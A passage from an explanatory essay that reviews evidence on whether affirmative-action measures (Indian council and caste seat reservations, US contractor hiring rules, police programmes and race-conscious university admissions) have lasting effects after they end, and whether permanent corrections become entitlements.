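The figures for Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh come from a much larger study, *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026), which followed more than 25,000 councils through four elections. An effect as large as Mumbai's would have been clear in its data.

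In Uttar Pradesh, the effect seems to fade with time. A reservation in 2015 raised women's chances of winning in 2021 by about five percentage points, but one in 2010 made no difference, and one in 2005 added about two points at most. Two reservations had no more effect than one. Women did better in councils reserved all three times, but that result disappeared when the researchers kept only districts where the assignment looked random. Women's success rate in posts that had not been reserved at the previous election rose from about 15 to 19 per cent. These results are roughly what we would expect if councils shared one stable state, women's chances were slowly improving in general, and reservations sped up that improvement a little.

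The reservations may also have barely changed who governed. Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood telephoned a random sample of council heads in Rajasthan. When someone answered the phone of a woman in a reserved post, the woman herself answered 9 per cent of the time and a male relative 85 per cent. In open posts, the elected head answered 76 per cent of the time. Rural women are less likely than men to own a phone (57 per cent compared with 81), but that difference is too small to explain the result. Voters who deal with a male relative learn nothing about whether a woman can govern, so these reservations can't show what would happen after a real change of power.

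In Jaipur, Rajasthan, women in reserved posts answered 32 per cent of the calls. This may help explain why Mumbai's reservations had a more lasting effect than Rajasthan's.

#### Reservations by caste

Reserving seats for India's Scheduled Castes, the groups once called untouchable, did not detectably improve their candidates' chances of winning after the reservations ended. Bhavnani (2016), in *Do the Effects of Temporary Ethnic Group Quotas Persist?*, tested this using the way seat numbers are rounded. The number of reserved seats in a district depends on its population, so a district entitled to 2.4 seats may get two while a nearly identical one entitled to 2.6 gets three. When officials redrew the boundaries in 1974 and 2008, some districts lost reserved seats because of rounding alone. Scheduled Caste candidates were no more likely to win there afterwards than in comparable districts,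 although the study was large enough to detect a gain of about two percentage points.

The gap returned, as it would if other castes kept an advantage. This was partly because Scheduled Caste incumbents did not stand again. Bhavnani can't tell whether they had performed badly or faced discrimination from parties and voters. Seats elsewhere were still reserved, so ambitious politicians may have moved to those.

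### Employers released from their duties

The best evidence that a correction can last after the rule behind it ends comes from American employers. From 1965, Executive Order 11246 required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. The duty ended when a firm lost its contracts. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) followed 36,030 workplaces that gained and later lost contractor status between 1978 and 2004, and compared them with workplaces whose firms never had a contract.

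In the five years after the duty began, the Black share of employees rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.5 per cent. The share kept rising after the duty ended, by another 0.8 points in five years, though growth slowed to about 0.17 points a year, from 0.32 just before the duty ended.

The rise is more striking given staff turnover, because if a firm had gone back to its old hiring, the Black share of its workforce would have gradually fallen as the people hired under the rule left. A rising share means that the firm was still hiring or keeping more Black workers than before. Miller thinks firms had invested in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff and job tests, and kept using them because they were useful. This fits the idea that the rule pushed firms into a different stable state, which is also Miller's conclusion.

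Firms that later won another contract kept up their hiring no more than those that didn't, which suggests that firms weren't keeping it up to prepare for another contract. An earlier study by Fidan Kurtulus found a much smaller effect, which disappeared within four years. According to Miller, this is because the study compared current contractors with a group that included former ones, whose hiring the rule had already changed.

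The study measures the workforce of individual employers, not total Black employment. Some of the people these firms hired might otherwise have found jobs elsewhere. The order covered firms employing about a quarter of American workers, so revoking it for all of them, as President Trump did in January 2025, may have different effects from one firm losing a contract.

Police forces show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (Miller and Segal, 2012) found that programmes imposed after discrimination lawsuits raised Black employment in American law enforcement by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. The gains stopped growing after the programmes ended, but had not eroded fifteen years later. Long police careers could explain much of this persistence, since an officer hired at 25 under a court order may still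 be serving at 45, regardless of how the force has hired since.

### Universities after race-conscious admissions

The effects of past admissions rules don't last in a university's student body, because nearly all the students leave within a few years. California's voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996. When the ban reached undergraduate admissions in 1998, the Black and Hispanic shares of new students fell sharply at Berkeley and Los Angeles, the most selective campuses.

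The US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at nearly all other colleges in June 2023. At MIT, Black students made up 5 per cent of the class that entered in 2024, down from an average of 13 per cent over the previous four years. Harvard reported that its share fell from 18 per cent in 2023 to 14 per cent in 2024 and about 12 per cent in 2025. Yale's share stayed at 14 per cent in 2024.

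The falls are consistent with a gap that returns when the correction ends. They show that the preferences were still needed at those colleges, but not that being ahead brings a group further advantage, because unequal schools and family wealth would have the same effect. Colleges also changed their recruitment, financial aid and test requirements around the same time, and some students stopped reporting their race. Students rejected by a selective college usually enrol somewhere else, so these figures are a poor measure of how many Black students go to college at all.

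In a model like Acharya and colleagues', the lasting benefit of admitting someone appears in the next generation, when that person's children apply. The Supreme Court had something similar in mind in 2003 when it said it expected racial preferences in admissions to be unnecessary in 25 years, but it ended them after 20. Enrolment in the first classes after a ban can't show whether the children of earlier graduates are better placed than they would have been without the preferences.

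### Does a lasting correction become an entitlement?

If a gap returns whenever the correction stops, one option is to make the correction permanent. Critics object that a benefit without an end date becomes an entitlement, which its holders defend whether or not they still need it. For example, India's Scheduled Caste seats date from 1937, and legislators have extended their constitutional expiry date several times. Bhavnani points out that the legislators assumed the seats were still necessary without testing whether they were.

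A permanent correction can also do harm. A quota can weaken the incentive to acquire a skill, as in Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, or cause resentment. J-PAL reports that men in West Bengal preferred male leaders by 1.45 points on a ten-point scale where no post had been reserved. It also reports that villagers stated a stronger preference for male leaders where there had been a quota, even though men there had come to accept that women could lead effectively.

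Hu and Chen reply that a correction can be permanent in law but temporary in effect. Once firms would hire at equal rates anyway, a rule requiring them to do so changes nothing and gives nobody a privilege. This argument applies to rules that respond to the gap, but not to a seat reserved for women, which excludes men however well women do in open elections.

The reply also depends on the gap eventually closing. Bhavnani's results suggest that reserved seats alone may not close it for Scheduled Caste politicians. A defender can say that a correction which only offsets a continuing disadvantage gives its recipients no net advantage. That is a fair answer as long as someone keeps checking that the disadvantage persists and that the correction doesn't exceed it. Legislators could check by lifting the reservation in a few randomly chosen districts at each election and counting who wins. They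 could then decide when to end the policy based on those results instead of setting a date.
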